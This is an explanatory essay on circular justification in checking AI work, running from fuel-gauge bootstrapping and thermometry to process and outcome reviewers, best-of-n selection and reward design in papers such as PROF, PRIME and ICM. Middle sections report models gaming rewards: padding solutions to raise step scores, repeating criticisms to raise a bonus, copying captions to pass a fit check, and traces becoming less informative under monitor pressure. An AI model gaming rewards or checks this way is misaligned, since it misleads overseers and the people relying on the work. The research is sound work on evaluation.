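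In an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion appears among the premises. Here the premises are about goldfinches and the conclusion is about perception, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the conclusion. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source, and he thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly all basic.

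In an example Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. In Titelbaum's retelling in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right on this occasion. She does this for many days without ever checking the tank. She then has a perfect track record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable.

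Vogel called this "bootstrapping" and used it against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her use of induction are all reliable, so every step seems to be justified under reliabilism.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is much wider, affecting any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Such theories make knowledge too easy. For example, a table looks red to me, so I conclude that it is red, and therefore that it isn't a white table under a red light. The logic is valid, but a white table under a red light would have looked the same. James Van Cleve pointed out that coherentism has the same problem, because a coherentist can go through the same steps and count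 the premises and the conclusion as justified together at the end.

Two reviewers are better placed than Roxanne because they can disagree. But that advantage shrinks if one learned from the other's verdicts, just as a second fuel gauge is a poor check on the first if both are wired to the same sensor.

### What is wrong with her track record

Titelbaum starts from the old idea that an investigation can't support a claim it couldn't have undermined. He defines a "no-lose investigation" of a claim by three conditions. The investigator has no justification for the claim beforehand. She knows that she won't end up with justification for denying it. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. He argues that no correct theory of justification would allow a no-lose investigation, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss.

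He gives the example of a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is false. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so it would be absurd for him to treat them as confirmation of the rumour.

The same point follows from elementary probability. Let H be the claim that the gauge is reliable and E a favourable track record. Then

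P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

Roxanne's method is certain to produce a favourable record, so P(E) = 1. Therefore P(H | E) = P(H), and the record gives her no reason to become more confident in H.

This diagnosis is useful for reviews because comparing two reviewers can test whether they catch one kind of error without testing whether they catch another. In the table, if the process reviewer missed every arithmetic slip, agreement with the outcome reviewer would fall from 95% to 78%. High agreement is therefore some evidence that both reviewers catch slips. But missing every misread input would not lower agreement, because the outcome reviewer misses them too.

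A related diagnosis uses sensitivity, the condition that a person would not have held a belief if it were false. Roxanne's trust in her gauge fails this condition because she would have trusted it even if it were broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a complication from Alvin Goldman. If our eyesight were randomly unreliable, we would notice the many inconsistent beliefs it gave us, but we might not notice a systematic error. Similarly, two readings a minute apart in a parked car would expose a needle that jumps about, but not one that always reads a quarter of a tank too high. Agreement between reviewers is likewise strong evidence against guessing, but not against a consistent fault they share.

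Other philosophers explain the fault by pointing out, correctly, that the track record wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted the gauge, because it relies on the gauge. This can't be the whole explanation, since nobody in the story doubts the gauge and Roxanne still learns nothing about its reliability.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that Roxanne's mistake is believing an unverified gauge about the fuel on the first day, rather than the circularity itself. He argues that it is very hard to object to her later steps. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can see that the gauge must be right today. It would be strange to allow her those two beliefs but require her to stay neutral about whether the gauge is right. After ten such days, it would be just as strange to let her believe that the gauge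 has made no errors but not that it is probably reliable.

If a hospital has no grounds for trusting an outcome reviewer's labels when it tests the process reviewer, it also has no grounds for trusting the outcome reviewer's verdict on a dose. It would therefore make little sense to find another outcome reviewer for the tests while still using the unverified one for real patients.

### The case for tolerating some circles

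A strict rule against using unverified sources is hard to follow. If we can use a source only after we know it is reliable, and can learn that only by knowing that some of its outputs are true, then we need a second source to check those outputs, and that source needs verifying too. Ancient sceptics raised this difficulty, which philosophers now call the problem of the criterion. Many philosophers accept some circularity rather than conclude that nobody knows anything. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban on bootstrapping is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions can block the absurd cases.

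Alston thought that a circular argument could justify trust in perception, provided perception is reliable. But he admitted that this offers "a stone instead of bread" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A believer in crystal balls can equally say that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its track record will show it. Alston later gave a practical defence, that people can't stop using perception and memory and have nothing better to replace them with. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a response to Alston, argues that accepting such arguments has more serious drawbacks than even he thought.

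Neither defence covers the review of AI systems. A process reviewer is not a basic source in Alston's sense, because a laboratory can measure the patient's clearance without it. Hospitals can also decline to use a reviewer. The laboratory's staff rely on their eyesight, and no one can prove without circularity that eyesight works, but everyone already accepts that circularity. That doesn't justify accepting further circularity that a blood sample would avoid.

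### Gravitational waves and thermometers

Scientists face a harder version of the problem when they build the first instrument of its kind. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's 1969 announcement that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To judge whether a detector was good, scientists had to know whether it should have detected anything. That depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which they needed a good detector to find out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He held that experiments alone could not end it, and that scientists settled the dispute partly through reputation and persuasion.

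Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his results. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that their own method of analysis found the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber had also reported signals that arrived at the same time in his detector and another group's, but those signals could not have been simultaneous, because a mix-up over time zones had put the two sets of records about four hours apart.

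Collins argued that the pulses are a good test only if real waves resemble them. That seems right, but the test still has some value. Mittal and Arike used a similar method when they planted errors in sound solutions to test AI reviewers. Missing the planted errors shows a flaw in a reviewer, but a reviewer that finds them may still miss the errors that models make on their own.

Thermometry is a good example of mutual justification leading to better standards. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could test a thermometer before there were other thermometers to compare it with. People accepted early instruments because they roughly matched the sense of hot and cold, then used them to correct that sense. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermometer gives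 one reading, and people came to trust the thermometer over their hands.

The next difficulty was choosing which liquid or gas to use in a thermometer. Mercury works well if it expands evenly as it gets warmer, but checking that requires already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without knowing it by requiring thermometers of one type to agree with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air.

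Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first. It worked here because the sense of hot and cold had some credibility to begin with, and because thermometers could fail Regnault's test, as the mercury ones did. The instruments also could not adjust to one another, since mercury in a given kind of glass expands the same way whatever the thermometer next to it reads.

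Even so, agreement among air thermometers could not reveal an error they all shared, which arose because real air deviates slightly from an ideal gas. James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated this deviation by measuring a different physical effect, the small change in temperature when gas is forced through a porous plug.

AI reviewers can improve in a similar way if something outside them can prove them wrong. In Lightman and colleagues' project, an answer key exposed the process reward model's mistakes and human labels corrected them. If the answer key had been another model's opinion, the same process could have made the two models agree more without making either more accurate. Training on another reviewer's verdicts also teaches a reviewer to pass Regnault's test, which a thermometer can't learn to do.

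### Models that check models

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas directly to AI. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) is about agents, which are models that call other programs as tools. In one example, an agent calls a "risk expert" that is really another language model. This second model returns "high risk", and the software stores the guess as an observation, as it would a database record. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering because the claim gains status by passing through an interface, although nobody has learned anything new about the world.

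Their theorem rests on three assumptions about the software:

- it treats the outputs of the agent and its tools as interchangeable claims;
- it accepts any tool's result as an observation;
- claims written by a model can influence which claims the software treats as established.

They conclude that circular justification is then unavoidable, however good the models are, because claims of one kind help certify others of the same kind. Their remedy is to label which tools can supply observations. Sensors, database queries, and fixed calculations on observations can, but a language model can't.

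The warning about interfaces is sound, but the theorem doesn't show that a second model's opinion is worthless. Two human witnesses also produce the same kind of claim, yet their agreement can be evidence. So can an independent second review that makes no new observation of the patient. A check is circular if it depends on the claim it is checking, and two outputs can be of the same kind without one depending on the other.

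The labels can also let through the error that matters. If the dosing system writes 2.5 litres an hour into the patient's record and later retrieves it from the database, the figure counts as an observation. Multiplying it out again is also allowed, because that is a fixed calculation. The type of tool that fetched the figure doesn't show who entered it, so someone has to trace that.

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator can't give different verdicts on two things that look identical to it, and can't discover this blind spot by examining them one at a time. Establishing this blind spot takes another evaluator that can tell the two apart, and that evaluator has blind spots of its own. Mahran concludes that this regress has no privileged end point.

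In one of his examples, which resembles process and outcome review, each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and an answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty kinds of solution. A judge who reads only the answer can sort solutions into ten groups, and an observer who reads only the reasoning can sort them into two, but together they can distinguish all twenty kinds. Adding a monitor helps only if it distinguishes two cases that the existing monitors can't tell apart. For the 40 mg dose, a laboratory result would do this, but another reader of the same write-up would not.

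Mahran's result about combining monitors shows that the regress is less threatening than it sounds, because reviewers with different blind spots can correct each other even if none of them is the best overall. A dipstick, for example, can reveal that a fuel gauge is faulty despite being useless for anything else. His theory also treats perception as exact, which he acknowledges is an idealisation, so it implies that asking the same judge twice adds nothing. Real judges make random errors, and repeating the question can average those out, though it won't remove a blind spot.

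The remaining question is what to do when two checks disagree. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers an agent that keeps a conclusion while judging that it isn't justified in believing it. Agolli constructs a case in which giving this self-assessment a veto over the agent's conclusions does harm. An outside evaluator has warned against 1,000 of the agent's conclusions, 900 of which come from unsound reasoning. An internal signal that the self-assessment can't use guides which conclusions the agent keeps.

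| Conclusions | From sound reasoning | From unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops | 5 | 855 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would change the result only in the 101 cases in the middle row, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. If keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping an unsound one loses one, the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. A reviewer's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy when it disagrees with another reviewer.

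The result depends on the scoring. In the middle row, keeping everything gains 57 points and loses 44, so the veto becomes the better rule once an unsound conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good, as it surely does for drug doses. The example also requires an internal signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured one.

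His own proposal is that a negative self-assessment should trigger a check, rather than the agent simply keeping or dropping the conclusion. The self-assessment should be able to veto conclusions only if evidence shows that this improves the results. He adds that disagreement alone can't show which side to correct. In each of two groups of cases, an agent might keep 140 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, with 95 of them sound in the first group and 45 in the second. The disagreements are the same in both groups, but a veto helps only in the second. Using the agent's track record to decide would not be bootstrapping, provided someone had compared its past conclusions with the facts.

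Checking only the disputed cases works in this example because just one of the 39 conclusions that both sides accept is unsound. It would fail for the two reviewers at the start of this section, because all 100 misread inputs are among the 772 write-ups that both reviewers passed, and none are among the 50 they disagreed on. If the hospital compared a random 50 of those 772 with laboratory records, it would expect to find about six misread inputs, with about a one in a thousand chance of finding none.

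## What happens when agreement is selected or rewarded

An AI system rarely has to submit its first attempt. The dosing system could write ten solutions, run both reviews on each, and submit one that passed both. Its developers could then train it on the solutions that passed, so that later ones pass more often. These practices can improve the work, but they also change how much evidence passing both reviews provides.

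### Trying until both reviews pass

With the two independent reviews from the earlier example, a sound attempt passes both with probability 0.81 and an unsound one with probability 0.09. If half of all work is sound, a single attempt that passes both is sound with probability 0.90.

Now let the system make up to ten attempts at each task and report one that passed. Suppose that for half of its tasks every attempt is sound, and for the other half every attempt is unsound because the system lacks something it needs to know. The probability that at least one of ten independent unsound attempts passes both reviews is

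1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

Ten sound attempts almost surely include a pass, so a reported pass is sound with probability 1 / (1 + 0.61), or about 0.62.

| Attempts allowed | Unsound tasks with at least one attempt that passes both | Probability that a reported pass is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.50 |

The reviewers are as accurate as before, and nobody has tried to fool them. But a pharmacist who sees only the reported solution and that it passed both reviews will think it is 90% likely to be sound, when the actual probability is 62%.

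This loss occurs because attempts at the same task tend to be sound or unsound together. If a separate coin toss decided whether each attempt was sound, the first to pass both reviews would be sound with probability 0.90, however many failed before it. Real systems fall between attempts that are fully independent and attempts that all share the same result, since they make some mistakes at random and others every time. Retrying is therefore a good remedy for a slip in multiplication but a bad one for a task that the system cannot do.

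The discarded attempts contain most of the missing evidence. In this example, about eight of ten sound attempts would pass both reviews, compared with about one of ten unsound attempts. If the attempts are independent, exactly one pass in ten is roughly 150,000 times as likely when they are all unsound as when they are all sound. Real attempts are less independent, so the true ratio would be far smaller, but a reviewer should still ask how many attempts the system made and what happened to the others.

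### Training on the work that passed

Training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, and it also changes the system that makes the attempts. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one problem and each solution earns a reward. An update then makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

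A simplified example shows how training can affect the reviews. As before, one quarter of the system's unsound write-ups are polished and pass each review 90% of the time, as sound work does. The other three quarters are clumsy and pass each review 10% of the time. The developers discard every write-up that fails either review, and the system learns to reproduce the mix that remains.

| Write-ups | Before training | Pass both reviews | Per 1,000 after training |
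|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 500 | 405 | 794 |
| Unsound but polished | 125 | 101 | 199 |
| Unsound and clumsy | 375 | 4 | 7 |

Training raises the share of sound work from 50% to 79%, but nearly all the remaining unsound work is now polished. Before training, passing both reviews raised the probability that a write-up was sound from 0.50 to 0.79. After training, it raises that probability only from 0.79 to 0.80, because training has removed almost every error the two reviews can detect.

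A developer who sees the work improve might reasonably keep the training and still be wrong to rely on the same reviews afterwards. The improvement also depends on how many errors the reviews could catch before training. If all the unsound work had been polished from the start, this training would have left the share of sound work at 50%.

### Using step scores as a filter

Developers have a good reason to combine the reviews, because rewarding answers alone also rewards luck. *Beyond Correctness* expresses this in a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and ε the probability that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average reward is

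α + ε(1 − α)

The second term is the reward for lucky answers. In one example, a model has to work out how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the other two. These sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so its later deductions are unsupported, but it still reaches the right answer, two.

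The obvious remedy, adding a process reward model's step scores to the reward, has several weaknesses. Developers usually train the reward model on a fixed set of solutions, so it may misjudge unusual solutions that appear as the model being trained changes. Averaging the step scores can also hide an error, since twenty steps that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.1 average 0.91. Using the lowest score instead makes the result depend on a single step, which the reward model may have misjudged.

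The process consistency filter (PROF), which *Beyond Correctness* introduced in September 2025, uses the scores more cautiously:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and an answer key marks each one right or wrong.
2. A process reward model scores every step, and the filter averages the scores for each solution. A large penalty removes right-answer solutions that consist of a single step or have 30 steps or more, if there are enough others.
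3. The filter separates right answers from wrong ones and decides how many to keep from each group. It keeps four in total, as close to two and two as possible.
4. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest step scores. Among the wrong answers, one version keeps those with the lowest step scores, and another version chooses at random.
5. GRPO updates the model on the four remaining solutions, with rewards that depend only on the answers.

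For example, suppose five solutions have right answers, with average step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and three have wrong answers, with average scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The filter keeps the right solutions that scored 0.9 and 0.8, and the first version also keeps the wrong ones that scored 0.4 and 0.2. The filter drops solutions where the two kinds of review conflict, such as a right answer with weak steps.

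The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Reward for answers only | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, random choice of wrong answers | PROF, step scores used in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

All three models did worse with step scores added to the reward than with an answer-only reward. The 7B model learned to write long, repetitive solutions, which raised its average step score. Filtering usually helped, though on LLaMA the version that used step scores in both groups did slightly worse than the answer-only reward.

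Filtering probably works better because step scores only decide which solutions the model learns from. A wrong answer with well-scored steps still earns the reward for a wrong answer. But filtering can be too selective. When the researchers increased the number of solutions per problem from 4 to 16 and still kept 4, accuracy rose and then fell. With more candidates, the filter is more likely to select solutions that the process reward model overrates, much as a system with more attempts is more likely to get unsound work past two reviews.

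The evidence that PROF improves reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Claude, acting as judge, found flaws in 26% of the right-answer solutions from the untrained 7B model. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. Filtering by step score therefore lowers the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. Claude also found flaws in 8% of right-answer solutions from the model trained with answer-only rewards and 6% from the model trained with PROF. These figures come from different samples than the 26%, so the comparison is rough, but rewarding answers alone seems to account for most of the drop in flaws.

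### Requiring both the answer and the reasoning to pass

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, pay a reward only if both checks succeed. (Their benchmark has no connection with the training method called PRIME that derives step scores from answers.) A language model acts as the verifier. It checks whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reasoning is sound and leads to that answer:

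reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the reasoning passes, otherwise 0)

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a circle with radius 2, and the model uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr. It gets 4π, which also happens to be the area. A reward based only on answers would credit this solution, but the combined reward should not.

The researchers trained two models with each kind of reward, using the same verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, for both. The combined reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 43.2% to 47.1% for Qwen3-14B. The larger model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 28.9% to 37.1%. But its score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

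These substantial gains are the strongest evidence here for using both reviews in training. They show that checking the reasoning helped the models answer correctly, but because the benchmarks score final answers, they don't show how often the trained models still reason badly.

The verifier also missed many right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested verifiers on 2,530 expert-labelled solutions, and GPT-OSS-120B correctly judged only 46% of the solutions of this kind. Four models built specifically for verification did so for 5% to 12%. The 46% probably understates how well GPT-OSS-120B does on ordinary work, because the researchers chose solutions on which it had given mixed verdicts. Across five verifiers, higher accuracy on the benchmark went with better results from training, although five is a small sample.

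A process check should be more useful when answers are easy to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly despite a poor critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. The researchers found that such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems, which have many possible answers.

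They rewarded a correct choice and added a bonus if the critique made the same main points as one written by a person. Comparing critiques with human ones worked much better than asking a model to judge them unaided. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on critiques were right 92% of the time with the human critique to compare and 73% without it. Training with the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second average, but its seven individual scores give 63.4%.)

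Even when human critiques were the standard, models raised their bonus without doing better work. An early version of the reward counted how many of the human's points the model covered, so the model learned to list an excessive number of criticisms. Under a later version, it repeated the same criticism, which raised the bonus while its choices became less accurate. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to look for repetition. This fixes one way of exploiting the reward, but a developer can't assume there are no others.

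### When the reward is for fit

Some developers reward agreement between the trace and the answer instead of checking whether each step is right. This agreement can increase even when neither the reasoning nor the answer gets better.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. When the reward depended on the answer alone, accuracy rose, but the reasoning traces increasingly reached a different conclusion from the answer. The researchers call agreement between trace and answer "faithfulness", though it shows only that the two match. They then rewarded a right answer only if another model judged that the trace supported it, and this restored the agreement.

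Separately, the researchers tried to make the models resist misleading text. They added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the counting and spatial questions, and made half of these additions correct and half wrong. This data helped the models ignore false captions. But when the researchers combined it with the reward for fit, training became unstable and the model began to copy whatever text it was given.

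In one test, a picture showed carrot sticks between hummus and chocolates, with a caption that called the carrots celery sticks. The model trained only on the extra data described the picture and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both methods repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks", so its reasoning and answer agreed but were both wrong.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct captions caused this. Copying one gives a right answer and a trace that supports it, so it earns the full reward with little work. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause, and results varied widely between training runs with different random seeds.

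A mismatch between the written reasoning and the answer can also be useful to a reviewer, because it shows that something besides that reasoning influenced the answer. Among the existing models tested, those that coped best with a false opening line were often the least consistent, because they gave the right answer after a trace that argued for the wrong one. If training removes the mismatch, the reviewer loses that warning, whether or not the model has started to use its reasoning.

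Another approach is to reward a model when its reasoning affects its decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The reward was

reward = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision, and 0 otherwise. This looks like a reasonable test of whether the model uses its reasoning. However, training that rewarded dependence didn't increase it, and the resulting model didn't do measurably better on separate tests of faithfulness than one trained only on correct decisions.

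The measure itself was probably at fault. Without any reasoning, this model decided to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short made it more likely to speak, regardless of what the reasoning contained. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. The reward therefore depended mainly on whether a full-length trace was present. They did find a modest effect of the reasoning's content when they compared the cut reasoning with filler, and they suggest that future rewards include such a control.

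GRPO also teaches the model nothing when all eight attempts at a problem make the same wrong decision, because every reward is zero and equals the group average. The bonus can't help, because it applies only to right decisions. After training, the model's explanations named the correct type of reason for speaking in 47% of cases, up from 38%. A process reviewer might well take that as progress in faithfulness, although the other tests showed none.

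### Rewards that pull against each other

Correctness and faithfulness can also conflict during training. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three "listener" models continue from each point. The original model earned a reward each time a listener reached the same answer it had, even if that answer was wrong.

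They compared this with other ways of training Qwen3-14B. The table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. "Hint mentioned" is how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The last two columns measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much worse its answers got when the researchers cut its trace short or put mistakes into it. A rise suggests that the model relies more on its trace.

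| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | Hint mentioned | Effect of cutting the trace | Effect of added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with listeners | −3.2 points | +4.1 points | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Correct answers | +2.8 points | −2.3 points | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| The sum of both | −1.5 points | −2.2 points | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mentioning hints | −4.9 points | +12.6 points | −0.04 | −0.03 |
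| Agreement with listeners, then correct answers in a separate stage | +1.8 points | +2.5 points | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Training on the sum of the two rewards left the model worse than the untrained model on both accuracy and hints, and the correctness part of the reward barely improved during training. Rewarding mentions of hints had the most uneven result. The model mentioned hints far more often, but it relied less on its reasoning by the other two measures. Tracking only hint mentions would have made this training look successful.

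The last row did better because each goal had its own training stage. Sivakumaran and colleagues first rewarded agreement with the listeners and then trained the model on correct answers, without training it on the text of the reasoning. The gains mostly disappeared with one randomly chosen listener, and hints improved much less with three copies of the model under training than with three different models.

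The improvements are only a few points, but they are more convincing than the gain from rewarding hint mentions, because they appear in measures the reward did not include. Even so, agreement with listeners is not evidence that an answer is right. Any competent listener who reads a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour will calculate 40 mg, so the wrong dose would earn the full reward.

Researchers have known since 2025 that optimizing a model against a monitor of its traces can make those traces less informative. Experiments in 2026 showed that rewarding a model for more faithful traces can raise one measure of faithfulness while others stay the same or get worse.

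### What the successful methods have in common

PROF, the combined reward in *PRIME* and the comparison with human critiques all check answers against a reference that the model being trained did not write. In all three, good reasoning cannot make up for a wrong answer. When Wang, Wang and colleagues also gave their bonus to critiques that came with wrong choices, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a small difference but in the expected direction.

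Zhao and colleagues also had an answer key, though, so a key alone isn't enough. The difference is probably in what the second check adds. Checking whether the steps are true can reject a lucky answer that the key would accept. But a copied caption passes a check on fit as readily as a careful description of the picture does, and copying is easier. If a model can pass a check without doing the work, training is likely to teach it to skip the work.

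Success also depends on how strongly training optimizes for the process check. The same kind of step scores helped when used to filter solutions but did harm as part of the reward, and the filter stopped helping when it had too many solutions to choose from. A fixed check becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the examples the check was trained on. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw this in a second model they trained to predict their bonus for data without human critiques. Its accuracy declined during training if they left it unchanged, but held up if they kept updating it on new comparisons with human critiques. The updates improved the final models by about one percentage point or less.

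All the models in these training experiments are small, and most of the gains are a few percentage points. Mendi and Bent found that repeated runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards, so a developer should repeat the training several times before concluding that a particular reward helped.

If the hospital trained its dosing system with the combined reward from *PRIME* and scored outcomes against an answer key based on measured clearances, the reward would encourage more careful reading of the notes. If an outcome reviewer instead recalculated the dose from the write-up, the same reward would only train the system to be consistent.

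The hospital should also keep some measured clearances out of the training, because a check that helped select a system's outputs can mislead when it is later used to evaluate them. Umbrela's scores, for example, were misleading for search results that Umbrela had reordered. Comparing the trained system's doses with measured clearances from patients excluded from the training would show whether the system has learned to find the right value.

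## When consistency alone recovers correct answers

Agreement among one system's answers is sometimes good evidence that they are correct. Since 2022, researchers have recovered correct answers without an answer key or human labels by looking for answers that fit together according to a language model. In the best results, this worked about as well as training on correct answers.

These methods usually start with a pretrained model, which has been trained to predict a huge amount of text but not to act as an assistant. Such a model may already have learned much about what makes a solution correct, and the methods aim to elicit that knowledge.

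### Finding labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). It takes a list of claims, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for the true and false labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds the results. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises.

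Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to one question can't both be true. Without these rules, the search can label every claim "true", which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, far too many to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
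2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it relabels the pair in whichever consistent way scores best.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

The search can return to claims it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

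### Four claims and two consistent labelings

Suppose the list has four claims about two common misconceptions.

| Claim | Correct labels | Myth labels |
|---|---|---|
| A swallowed watermelon seed passes through the body | True | False |
| A swallowed watermelon seed grows in the stomach | False | True |
| Blood in the veins is red | True | False |
| Blood in the veins is blue | False | True |

Neither labeling contradicts itself. Suppose the model initially assigns a 70% probability to the labels coming from a careful source and 30% to their coming from a believer in myths. The careful source labels each claim correctly 90% of the time, and the believer gives the myth label 90% of the time.

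After three correct labels, the model assigns a probability near 1 to the source being careful, and 0.90 to a fourth correct label. It also assigns 0.90 to a fourth myth label after three myth labels, because it then assigns a probability near 1 to the source believing in myths.

| Labeling | Mutual predictability | Probability of all four labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.42 | 0.459 |
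| Myth | −0.43 | 0.197 |
| Correct about seeds, myth about blood | −6.64 | 0.008 |

Mutual predictability easily rules out the mixed labeling but hardly distinguishes the truth from the myth. The probability of the whole set favours the truth by a factor of 2.3, which comes almost entirely from the model's initial confidence of 70% to 30%. If the model had started out 70% confident that the source believed in myths, the two probabilities would be reversed.

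Real models can favour the truth more strongly than the one in the example above, where a search that started with only wrong labels would probably get stuck on the myth labels. When Wen and colleagues started the search this way on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately.

### Results against correct labels

Wen and colleagues compared Llama models learning from ICM's labels with the same models learning from outside labels. The outside labels were correct answers in the first three tasks and ordinary human judgments in the last.

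| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The mathematics result is especially relevant because a solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its final answer passed a check. ICM therefore recovered judgments about whether work was sound, without using process review or outcome review. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used ICM to label moral judgments and found that it beat both pretrained models and chatbots, although they measured success by agreement with a benchmark's moral labels.

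Wen and colleagues also used ICM in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another model assigned the scores, so this is weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from correct labels to which the researchers had added random errors to match ICM's accuracy. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes probably fit that understanding too, which would make them hard to find by looking for inconsistencies.

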